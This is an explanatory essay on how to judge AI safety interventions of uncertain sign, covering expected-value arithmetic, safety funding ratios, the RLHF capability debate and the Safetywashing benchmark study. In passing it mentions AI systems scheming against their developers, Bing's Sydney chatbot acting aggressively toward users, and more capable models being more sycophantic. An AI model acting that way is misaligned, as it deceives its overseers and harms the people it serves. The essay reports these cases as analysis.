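# Net-positive versus merely not net-negative interventions in AI safety: how to choose when the sign of an action is uncertain

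## What "net positive" can mean

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risks of advanced AI, such as people using it to do great harm or losing control of it. An intervention is any project with that aim, whether research, a bill, a campaign, a company or a grant. Interventions can backfire, and the people who fund or work on them often cannot tell beforehand which ones will. Some therefore look for projects that are unlikely to do harm, while others look for projects that could do a lot of good and accept that a few will go wrong.

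Both attitudes appeared in the March 2026 comments on *AI Safety Needs Startups*, a post on the LessWrong forum. The post argues for companies that sell safety tools to firms using AI, on the ground that companies find money, staff and customers more easily than charities do. One reader objected that safety companies had so far kept to their purpose very badly, so anyone founding one should have to meet a very high standard and explain why the plan would work when so many earlier ones had not. Someone defending the post replied that, by some estimates, the money going into AI capabilities exceeds the money going into safety by roughly 250 to 1. In that situation, they argued, finding approaches that "could be strongly net positive" matters more than finding ones that are "likely not net negative", and being so averse to risk about a whole category of intervention has significant downsides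 too.

Those two phrases describe different quantities. "Likely" refers to the probability of doing harm. "Strongly" refers to the amount of good, and "could" leaves the probability of that good unstated. Much of the disagreement is about which of these quantities a funder should care about.

### Better or worse than what

The sign of an action is positive if it makes the world better and negative if it makes the world worse, usually compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article from a non-profit that gives career advice, illustrates this with a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The bystander revives the injured person but permanently damages their spine. The paramedics would have saved the person without damaging the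 spine, so the difference the bystander made was the spinal injury.

A control group can sometimes show what would have happened without an intervention. Scared Straight, an American programme meant to deter children from crime, increased it on net, as 80,000 Hours explains. Offending fell among the children who took part, which made the programme look successful, but it fell faster among children who did not. AI safety has no such control group, because there is only one world to observe. If a company sells a tool that blocks real attacks, the net effect still depends on whether a rival would have sold the same tool six months later, what the company's engineers would have done instead, and whether the tool kept somebody else from building a better one.

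Another difficulty is that people who agree about what a project will do can disagree about whether that is good. *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, contains several examples. In an October 2025 interview, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, chose alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) as his example precisely because it "seems really nice". A new technique for catching AI systems that scheme against their developers might excite people so much that they drop another approach that would have worked. Or the technique might work fairly well and persuade everyone that the problem is closer to being solved than it is.

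In these cases, it is hard to predict what will happen. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a case in November 2025 where the difficulty is weighing one danger against another. Some people who fear losing control of AI want only a few companies to build it, because a few companies can coordinate and a regulator can watch them. But those few companies would then control a very powerful technology, and Toner thinks history shows that such concentration tends to go badly. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

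Two people can agree on what a policy does and still disagree about whether it is net positive, because they start with different estimates of the risk. Suppose a policy halves the chance of losing control of AI but adds one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad seizure of power. For someone who puts the initial chance of losing control at 1 in 2, the policy removes 25 points of risk and adds one, so it is net positive. For someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000, the policy removes only 0.05 points and adds one, so it is net negative.

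### Three standards

A project is *not net-negative* if it is unlikely to do more harm than good. This standard depends only on the probability of net harm, so a paper that nobody reads meets it, as does a fellowship that has no effect on the fellow. The standard needs a cut-off, because "unlikely" might mean one chance in twenty or one in three, and the reply of March 2026 gives none.

A project is *net positive in expectation* if its expected value is above zero. The expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, with harms counted as negative. A small chance of a large harm can therefore outweigh a large chance of a small benefit.

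A project is *strongly net positive* if its expected good is large compared with that of the best other use of the same money and people. To be merely net positive, it only has to be better than not doing it, so a net-positive project can easily be a poor use of a good researcher's year.

*What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a 2025 LessWrong thread, touched on the gap between these last two standards. The original poster, who was working on a venture to automate safety research, reported getting opposite verdicts on the same startup from different people, and occasionally from the same person a month apart. One commenter thought it "relatively easy to be net-positive", since a company need only avoid harm in expectation and help in any way. The commenter guessed that almost any technology startup could do this if it had reasonable people in charge and did not accelerate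 AI, but considered how to make a safety company that is "substantially positive on safety" a very different question.

Another participant denied even the easy part, claiming that the median idea someone believes to be net positive is in fact net negative. This participant then partly withdrew the claim, saying that general-purpose companies at the frontier of AI had all done net harm, but that narrow companies with almost no chance of hastening AGI (roughly, AI that matches people in every area) were probably net positive.

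After that correction, the two views are fairly close. Both commenters think a company can easily be net positive if it stays well away from the frontier. Neither offered measurements, so these are informed impressions at best, but they suggest that the hard part is staying away. The first commenter observed that people who expect very powerful AI before the rest of the world does will, if they start optimizing for profit, tend to focus on that technology, because that is where they have an edge. Founders of safety companies come largely from this group, so the favorable view of technology startups in general is weak evidence about safety companies.

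### Before the fact and after it

All three standards are *ex ante*, meaning they judge a project on what people knew before they acted. An *ex post* judgement looks at what happened. The reader who complained about the record of safety companies argued from outcomes, while the person who replied argued from prospects, which is one reason their views were hard to reconcile.

An action with negative expected value can still turn out well. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 post, discusses schemes in which funders pay for good results afterwards by buying certificates from a project's early backers. A commenter imagined a project with an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. Its expected value is minus half a life, but half the time it saves someone and kills no one, so it looks like a success to an evaluator who sees that result. The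 post warns that hindsight will then make the original decision look better than it was.

The post also explains why such a scheme could reward bad bets. A certificate for a disastrous project is worth nothing, the same as one for a useless project, so investors profit from good outcomes but don't pay for the harm done by bad ones. If a project has a 10% chance of ending well, and its certificates would then sell for $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today, even if every investor thinks the project is net negative.

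The opposite mistake is to condemn a reasonable bet because it lost. Outcomes are still evidence, and a run of failures should raise our estimate of the chance that the next project fails, if the run is long enough and the projects are similar enough. The reply under *AI Safety Needs Startups* questioned whether anyone had enough examples to call it a pattern.

### Two grants

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects, at the same cost. The safe grant has a 95% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 5% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. The bold grant has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 60% chance of changing nothing and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. The figures are invented and the unit is arbitrary. The expected values are:

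Safe grant: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

Bold grant: 0.10 × 100 + 0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × (−10) = 7

The safe grant is far more likely to help, but it has the lower expected value. The bold grant is three times as likely to do harm as good, yet its rare success is so large that its expected value is nearly eight times as high. A funder who tolerates at most a 10% chance of harm will approve the safe grant as not net-negative and reject the bold one. If these are the only two uses for the money, though, the safe grant is far from strongly net positive.

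The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several technical meanings of the word, including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. The bold grant is six times as risky as the safe one in the first sense (30% against 5%) and sixty times as risky in the second (3 units of expected harm against 0.05). Neither measure includes the good a grant might do.

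The spread of outcomes doesn't measure harm either, because it includes gains as well as losses. It is usually measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value. The safe grant's variance is 0.19 and the bold grant's is 981. About 865 of that 981 comes from the chance of gaining 100 and about 87 from the chance of losing 10, so a funder who rejected the bold grant for its variance would be rejecting it mostly for its possible gain.

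The other rows of this table change one feature of a grant at a time.

| Grant | Chance of helping | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe grant | 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bold grant | 10% | 30% | 10 | 7 |
| Bold grant, larger harm | 10% | 30% | 30.3 | 0.9 |
| Bold grant, still larger harm | 10% | 30% | 33.3 | 0 |
| Bold grant, every failure harmful | 10% | 90% | 10 | 1 |
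| Safe grant, larger harm | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0 |

If a failed bold grant does H units of harm, its expected value is 10 − 0.3H. This equals the safe grant's 0.9 when H is about 30 and reaches zero when H is about 33. Between those two points, the bold grant is still net positive in expectation but worse than the safe one. An error of a tenth in estimating the harm is enough to cross that range. But a funder who estimates the harm at 10 units would have to be too low by a factor of about three before the safe grant became the better choice.

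How likely an error of that size is depends on the project, and the exchange about startups left the question open. The critic gave a view on how often safety companies go bad, and the respondent on how much good the successes might do, but neither put a figure on the harm. The respondent did acknowledge, in a parenthesis, that a few failures among the leading AI companies might make the whole for-profit structure strongly net negative, which is the case of the bold grant with a large H.

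With these figures, raising the chance of harm cannot by itself reverse the ranking, whereas tripling the size of the harm nearly does. Suppose the harm stays at 10 and every bold grant that does not succeed backfires, so that the chance of harm rises from 30% to 90%. The bold grant's expected value falls to 1, which is still slightly above the safe grant's.

This is also why sign and size are not always enough to describe a project. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson writes impact as magnitude times direction and argues that some people focus too much on direction, partly because unquestionably good work is easier on the conscience. He runs a safety startup himself and calls his view an uninformed intuition. The formula works when a project would do as much good if it went right as harm if it went wrong. If that amount is M and the chance of the right direction is p, the expected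 value is (2p − 1) × M, which is 0.9 for the safe grant, where M is 1. A project with a 51% chance of the right direction would need an M of 45 to match it. The bold grant does not fit the formula because its success would be ten times the size of its failure, so no single M describes both.

Even the safe grant, which is 95% likely to do 1 unit of good, can have zero or negative expected value if its possible harm is much larger than its benefit. If the remaining 5% is a chance of 19 units of harm, the expected value is zero. At 40 units of harm, it is about −1, which makes the grant a bad bet even though it would help nineteen times in twenty and almost any funder would accept it as not net-negative.

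## The argument that avoiding harm is too weak a target

The reply of March 2026 that defended safety startups gave its case in a couple of sentences and left several steps for the reader to fill in. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The money and people devoted to AI safety are few beside the size of the problem.
2. Work that merely avoids harm changes little.
3. Value is very unequally distributed across projects, so a small number account for most of it.
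4. The projects with the largest upside tend to carry a real chance of harm.
5. So a funder who screens projects on their probability of harm discards most of the value that the money could have bought.

The conclusion about screening depends on the claims that projects are unequal and that upside is linked to harm. If either is false, a cautious funder may lose very little. Scarcity and the small effect of merely harmless work explain why the loss would be serious if it occurred.

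### How small the resources are

The reply attributed its ratio of roughly 250 to 1 to "some estimates" without naming any. The closest published match is in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post by Apart, which runs AI safety hackathons and fellowships. The post compares more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, a ratio of about 268 to 1. It refers to 2024 and 2025 as future years, so if the reply's ratio came from this post, it was about two years old when the reply used it.

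A commenter asked whether the $67 billion already included a great deal of work on reliability, security, monitoring and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and the reply conceded that it did. The ratio therefore compares nearly everything investors put into AI with the much narrower set of self-described AI safety projects.

Newer figures give a different ratio, but AI investment still far exceeds giving to AI safety. The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 directory of grantmakers, add up to about $0.55 billion of giving in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, a ratio of about 520 to 1 for that year. The AI Safety Research Fund, a non-profit that raises money for safety grants and so has some interest in a striking number, arrived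 at 2,800 to 1.

| Estimate | AI investment | Safety funding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | $67 billion a year | $250 million | about 270 to 1 |
| Stanford HAI and *AI safety funder bulletin*, 2025 | $285.9 billion (US, private) | about $550 million (grantmakers) | about 520 to 1 |
| AI Safety Research Fund, 2025 | $360 billion (projected) | $110–130 million | 2,800 to 1 |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The bulletin covers grantmakers, so it leaves out what AI companies and governments spend directly on safety. According to the bulletin, its figures are often best guesses and some money may appear in two rows. Its 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose program covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, which a stricter count would exclude.

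Company spending would narrow the gap, but probably not by much. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and thought the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The ratio may well be falling. On the bulletin's numbers, safety giving should more than triple between 2025 and 2026, so AI investment would have to grow as fast to keep the ratio at 520. *AI safety funder bulletin* adds that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have long been in the field. The growth comes mostly from existing donors giving more.

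On any of these counts, safety funding is tiny beside AI investment. But the ratio doesn't show how much spending the problem warrants, or what another dollar would achieve. The economist Charles Jones tried to estimate the right amount by running 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, how soon it might arrive and how well money could reduce it. The optimal spending came to slightly more than 8% of GDP (Stanford GSB, 2026), but it was zero in about a third of the scenarios, because the risk was negligible or efforts to reduce it would not work.

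### What scarcity does to the sign

Neither of those two reasons for spending nothing involves the spending doing harm. Jones's result therefore bears on how much a successful effort is worth, not on whether a given effort would succeed or do damage. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, took his paper to show that the field is underfunded by a factor of more than a thousand (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). Even if so, a particular project could still do more harm than good.

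Scarcity normally raises the value of a success, because the best opportunities are still open when little money has gone in. It can turn a bad bet into a good one only if it raises the value of success by a larger factor than it raises the harm from failure. If a failure of the bold grant did 40 units of harm instead of 10, the grant's expected value would be 10 − 12 = −2. If scarcity then doubled only the value of success, the expected value would rise to 20 − 12 = 8. If it doubled the harm too, the expected value would be 20 − 24 = −4.

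Which of these happens depends on the kind of harm. A common worry is that safety research speeds up AI in general, and for this harm the ratio is reassuring. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in a public question-and-answer thread in 2021 that even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work that people would regret losing if AI moved faster. At a ratio of 520 to 1, a dollar that enlarges the safety effort by some percentage would enlarge the AI effort by only 1/520 of that percentage.

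Someone in the thread replied that this understates the influence of safety researchers. If they are right about AI safety, they understand some important things that the rest of the field gets wrong, so their ideas could advance AI by more than their numbers suggest. That is a fair correction, though nobody in the thread estimated the size of this effect. But if speeding up the AI effort by 1% does as much harm as enlarging the safety effort by 1% does good, an idea would have to be worth several hundred times as much to AI developers as to safety researchers for the harm to cancel the benefit.

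The small size of the safety field, however, makes harm to the field itself more serious. A charismatic project that leads twenty people down a dead end does far more damage to a field of a few hundred than to a field of a hundred thousand. The same goes for a campaign that makes legislators distrust everyone who talks about AI risk. A funder can therefore cite the 250-to-1 ratio as a reason to worry less about speeding up AI, but not as a reason to worry less about backfiring in general. It is perhaps also a reason to worry more about harming the few people who work on safety.

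### Useless work and harmful work

In the same thread, someone asked Christiano to imagine that, a hundred years from now, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. He gave several answers, then added that for anyone making a serious effort to do good, the possibility that the "work doesn't matter" is typically far more important than the possibility that it was net bad. He thought the average project in the world was different, with negative effects that were fairly large compared with its positive ones.

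His reason was that large accidental effects are rare. Changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort, so a project that aims at one result seldom produces an equally large unintended one. He thought that people in his community who worried about a big downside were often making a "huge quantitative error". In his view, foreseeable side effects would rarely matter much overall unless the project was predictably pointless anyway.

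If a project has an expected benefit of 10 and a foreseeable side effect of −1, the side effect is a minor correction. It would change the decision only if the benefit were about 1 or less, and a project with a benefit that small is hardly worth doing anyway. Christiano applied this reasoning to his own work, arguing that if alignment research was not helping much, he had more important reasons to stop than the chance that it sped up AI.

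He expected the numbers to be different for people who try to gain political power or influence, and for work that undermines other people's plans or aims to hurt them. He also sympathized with extreme caution in biosecurity, where making things worse seems easier than making them better. These exceptions follow from his reasoning. In a fight over power, harm comes from people working hard against each other rather than by accident, and in biology one published method can do great damage with little further effort.

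One participant objected that AI research itself began as the kind of project a well-meaning person would start. Somebody wanted a machine to do useful tasks, and the result had a serious chance of being very bad for the world. The participant therefore thought that projects in the same domain deserve particular suspicion. They agreed that useless work is the bigger problem, but said people already think far more about avoiding useless work than about avoiding harm, so an occasional reminder about harm is worth having. Christiano accepted that people should sometimes reflect on whether they are making the world worse, but he objected to people letting tentative arguments paralyze them.

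The participant's point about attention holds even if Christiano is right about the relative sizes of the two problems. The smaller problem can still be the better one to check for next if nobody has checked for it yet. However, both were giving impressions, and Christiano had a large personal stake in the field he was judging.

None of this quite establishes that harmless work changes little. The reply of March 2026 gave many AI safety research organizations as examples of work that is likely not net negative, and some of them may do a great deal of good. Christiano's view supports the narrower claim that a funder who checks only for harm fails to check whether a project will have little effect, which is the more common way of failing.

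He also estimated that about half of all well-intentioned actions turn out to make the world worse, through chains of consequences that nobody could trace. If he is right, a funder who required a low chance of any net harm would have to reject nearly everything, so a usable screen has to be limited to foreseeable harm.

### Where most of the value lies

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the best-known case for accepting frequent failure. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the organization would support work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that the best philanthropy resembles a "hits business", where a few enormous successes account for much of the total impact and make up for many failures. He acknowledged that this approach required very different principles from those of GiveWell, the charity evaluator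 he had co-founded.

Some of the best data on how much projects differ in effectiveness comes from global health. In a 2013 essay, *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared published estimates of how many years of healthy life various treatments and prevention programs provide per $1,000. The estimates ranged from 0.02 years to 300, with a median of 5, so the highest was about sixty times the median. Some of that spread comes from error. In 2011, GiveWell found that spreadsheet mistakes had made one of the estimates, for a deworming treatment, about a hundred times too high. The highest estimates on a list are more likely than others to be inflated by mistakes, which is also a reason to doubt the forecasts of bold AI safety projects.

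AI safety has no unit like a year of healthy life, so no similar table exists for its grants. The claim that a few AI safety projects produce most of the value rests on analogy with health, science and venture capital. The analogy is reasonable but can mislead in two ways.

*Hits-based giving* defends a funder who loses the money when a grant misses its goal, and it treats the usual failed grant as worth zero. Startup investors face a similar limit, because a bankrupt company can cost them no more than they put in. A safety project, however, can do harm, which makes its value less than zero. If a project has a 10% chance of gaining 100 units, its expected value stays positive as long as failures in the other 90% of cases each do no more than 11 units of harm. The case for hits therefore still holds when failures do some harm, provided that the typical failure is at most about a ninth as bad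 as the success is good.

The other mistake is to assume that projects with unequal results had unequal expected values beforehand. Lottery tickets have extremely unequal results but identical expected values before the draw. If AI safety projects are like that, a screen that rejects three in ten of them loses about three tenths of the value, because it is no more likely to reject the winners than the rest. The screen would discard most of the value only if the rejected projects had looked more valuable beforehand. Ord's figures can show such a difference because they compare types of program that a funder can tell apart in advance, which figures on startup returns mostly do not.

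Being a long shot also doesn't count in a project's favor, because a higher chance of achieving the same benefit is always better. This holds even if the biggest opportunities are often the least likely to succeed, as defenders of ambitious projects sometimes observe.

### Whether the best projects are the dangerous ones

The link between upside and harm is the weakest part of the argument. The best reason to believe it is that influence can do good or harm. Christiano's answers to the question about his own research fit this. He thought he might have crowded out better researchers, or claimed ideas that others would have developed further. He might have argued forcefully for wrong conclusions. If he is 80% confident in a view and persuades people of it, there is a 20% chance he has pushed them the wrong way. He might also have given cover to irresponsible projects, made people less worried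 about alignment, or hastened dangerous AI. All of these harms require that people read his work and act on it, as does most of the good it could do.

But this shows that influence increases the *size* of the possible harm, whereas the screen limits its *probability*. Suppose somebody scales up the safe grant a hundredfold, giving it a 95% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 90, far above the bold grant's 7, and a funder who tolerates a 10% chance of harm would approve it. The screen disfavors ambitious projects only if ambition makes harm more likely, which would have to be shown separately.

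The further claim is plausible for some kinds of work. Christiano's exception for political power is one example, because a serious bid for influence provokes opponents that a small one may not. But he also said that bids for power were not the main cases where people in his community worried about doing harm. Starting a new company at the frontier of AI may be another example, since the company must build the dangerous technology to have its effect.

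Some interventions, however, have done a lot of good without risking serious harm. Volvo opened its patent on the three-point seatbelt to other carmakers, and by one common estimate the belt has saved about a million lives. A commenter under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* estimated that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, and that the money almost certainly helps.

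There is little evidence from AI safety, but an admission by the largest funder counts against the link between screening for harm and losing value. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and that it is now catching up. If it is right, a good deal of value lay in technical research, which the March 2026 reply had largely classed as low in harm. That value was lost because the funder acted late, and a screen for harm need not have caused the delay.

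Someone defending the argument can answer that funders choose only from projects that nobody has funded yet. If every funder likes projects with a large upside and little danger, those get funded first, and the ambitious projects left over will tend to be dangerous. Upside and danger can then be positively correlated among the remaining projects even if they are unrelated in general.

This answer conflicts with the premise that resources are scarce. If AI safety is as short of money as the ratios suggest, funders could not have paid for all the safe and valuable projects, so many should be left. Coefficient Giving itself thinks it very likely that other philanthropists could fill high-impact gaps. The answer becomes more plausible as more money arrives, and much more will arrive in 2026 if the bulletin's forecast is right. It is therefore hard to argue both that resources are very scarce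 and that upside is strongly linked to danger. Both could be true if the field lacks good people to run projects. Money alone would not then exhaust the safe and valuable ideas, but neither cautious nor bold funders could get the remaining ones carried out.

### What the screen discards

The conclusion clearly holds when there are only the two grants to choose from. A funder who limits the chance of harm to 10% can accept only the safe grant, and so gives up 6.1 of the 7 attainable units of value, or 87%. A funder who tolerates a one-in-three chance of harm can accept either grant, and so can choose the better one and get all 7 units.

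The 87% figure assumes that no project passing the screen is better than the safe grant. Suppose there is also a *clean* grant, with a 7% chance of 100 units of good and no chance of harm. Its expected value is 7, the same as the bold grant's. The funder can afford ten grants and has plenty of safe and bold ones to choose from, but only a limited number of clean ones. Without a screen, the best ten grants have a total expected value of 70, however many of them are clean. With a 10% limit on the chance of harm, the funder takes every clean grant and fills the remaining places with safe ones.

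| Clean grants available | Value with the screen | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 87% |
| 2 | 21.2 | 70% |
| 4 | 33.4 | 52% |
| 5 | 39.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 70.0 | 0% |

The screen discards most of the value when clean grants can fill at most four of the ten places. Its effect therefore depends heavily on how many harmless, high-value projects are available. A funder with $1 million could reasonably follow a different rule from one with $1 billion, because the smaller funder may find enough clean grants to spend its whole budget, while the larger one may run out of them.

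A defender of the screen can say that it protects against harm that everyone has underestimated. Suppose some grants that look like the bold one would do 100 units of harm when they fail, instead of 10. Each of these has an expected value of 10 − 30 = −20. If more than about 23% of the bold-looking grants are like this, and the funder can't tell which, the average bold-looking grant is worth less than the safe grant, and refusing them all is the better policy. If Christiano is right that large accidental effects are rare, the share is probably well under 23%, at least outside his exceptions.

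### When the argument goes through

So the argument works for a funder who has more money than the clean projects can absorb, can recognize valuable projects before they succeed, and can justify an upper limit on the harm. With the bold grant's odds, that limit is about 30 units for a success worth 100. Scarcity by itself meets none of these conditions, and it makes the first one harder to meet.

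Technical research with a likely but small side effect on AI capabilities probably comes closest. A strict limit on the probability of harm might exclude it, even though the harm would usually be small compared with the benefits of success. Bids for political power are much further away, because there is no obvious limit to how bad their outcomes could be and Christiano's reassurance does not cover them. Where the argument works, it supports comparing expected harm with expected good instead of limiting the chance of harm, but it does not support choosing projects *because* they are risky. For the bold grant, the expected harm is 3 units and the expected good is 10.

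## How work meant to make AI safer can do harm

Christiano thinks that large accidental harms are rare. Whether he is right depends on how the harm would come about, and people who worry about backfiring describe several ways. Safety research might speed up AI development in general, or persuade people that AI is safer than it is. Developers might respond to a safety improvement by taking bigger risks. A weak project can displace a better one, a law or a campaign can backfire, and a test of a dangerous system can harm someone outside the laboratory.

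There are also stranger worries, with almost no evidence either way. Attempts to control AI systems might turn those systems against people, or might wrong the systems if they have interests of their own. Preventing a takeover by AI might make a takeover by some group of humans more likely, which could conceivably be worse. There is some evidence about the more ordinary ways safety work can do harm, though its quality varies a lot.

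### Speeding up AI

A capability externality is a speed-up in AI capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect. In the usual account, a researcher finds a way to make a model behave better, which also makes it a better product. The improved product attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for more powerful models sooner than anyone would otherwise have built them. That leaves less time to make those models safe.

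Safety research can also make models more capable directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of truthfulness, which can mean accuracy, honesty or calibration (a calibrated model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time). Every AI developer already wants accuracy, so a grant for truthfulness may pay for ordinary capabilities research. The paper advises researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead, and to report any gain in capabilities next to the gain in safety. A better safety score reduces risk if nothing else changes, but often the model has also become more capable.

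### The dispute over human feedback

The longest argument about a capability externality concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Usually, people rate the answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. Most researchers he talked to then thought it was impractical because human judgements are expensive. He considered using automatically generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that a demonstration with real people would be more compelling. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply the method to language models, and it finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later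 took over the team, and part of it began putting the results into products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

At the end of 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people who worried about AI came to think RLHF, a safety technique, had helped set off a commercial race.

Christiano defended the work in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that difficult alignment problems are hard to make progress on until someone has implemented the basic solutions. Researchers can learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, use many of the same techniques.

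He didn't think RLHF had mattered much commercially. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable to them. He also thought that holding back useful techniques delays AI progress less than it seems to, because people underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they realize what it can do. Someone replied that it would be better if people realized this and still decided not to rush.

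Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and would perhaps make powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Christiano's main critic in the comments was baffled by the claim that RLHF mattered little, since RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had impressed people because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed soon anyway, probably with GPT-4.

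Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared definitions. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that AGI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least 4 to 8 weeks.

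Within weeks, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, nicknamed Sydney, that gave both sides a possible test. Sydney was aggressive toward users. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took its behavior as proof that alternatives to RLHF did not produce a usable product. Others suspected poor training data, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. A comparison of two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, was also inconclusive because the models might have differed in other ways.

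Another participant argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or was net negative because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. He added that a negative effect still has to be weighed against the positive ones, because most things have some negative effects.

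He is right that the existence of a harm doesn't settle whether the work was net negative. But the first half of the dilemma has some force, because others would have done the work anyway, which reduces its benefits as well as its harms. The remaining benefit is an early start on the next step, and Christiano conceded that this had helped less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up techniques did not work well on models as small as GPT-3. He had underestimated the necessary size by about a factor of a hundred, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He also thought the best argument that he had done harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all.

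A 2024 study, discussed in the next part, found that tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences largely measure its general capability. This supports the critics' view that training for human approval is close to the same thing as making a better product, but it doesn't show by how many weeks RLHF sped up AI development. More recently, people have raised the same worry about interpretability and evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

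The estimates in weeks are guesses by people with strong views, and neither side measured the benefits in the same unit. If the speed-up was as small as Christiano thought, even a small safety benefit from RLHF research would outweigh the lost time. He added that losing weeks early does little harm, because very little work to reduce the risk was going on in 2018. Even a loss as large as the critic estimated might be justified if later alignment work needed the technique. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race and made regulation harder. That harm can't be measured in weeks, and the two sides never really settled the point.

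### A false sense of security

Safety work can do harm without speeding up AI development if it makes people think AI is safer than it is. For example, a company might report better results on a safety test, which makes regulators, customers or its own managers less cautious, and then release a system it would otherwise have held back.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety tests measure anything that ordinary progress in AI would not deliver by itself. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. They then gave each model a capability score, based on the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by results on each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation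 between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always looks safer, and −100% means that it always looks less safe.

| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
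| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | does not just agree with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the top four rows measure capability at least as well as a typical capability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely, and Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could improve its scores on them simply by training a larger model. They call it safetywashing when someone presents such gains as progress on safety.

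The bottom rows of the table are more worrying because the more capable models flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A developer who points to rising scores in the top half may therefore be describing a model that has become more dangerous in other ways.

A safety benchmark may also correlate highly with capability because the problem it measures shrinks as models grow. If bigger models repeat fewer misconceptions, for example, that problem is getting smaller, and Ren and colleagues infer that safety researchers should work on problems that scale will not solve. A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful for comparing two techniques on the same model. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it mixes accuracy with calibration, but it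 may still show which technique improves calibration on a single model. *Safetywashing* replies that researchers seldom stick to such careful uses once a benchmark becomes popular. Developers such as Google DeepMind had reported one bias test as a safety result, although its creators designed it only as a point of comparison.

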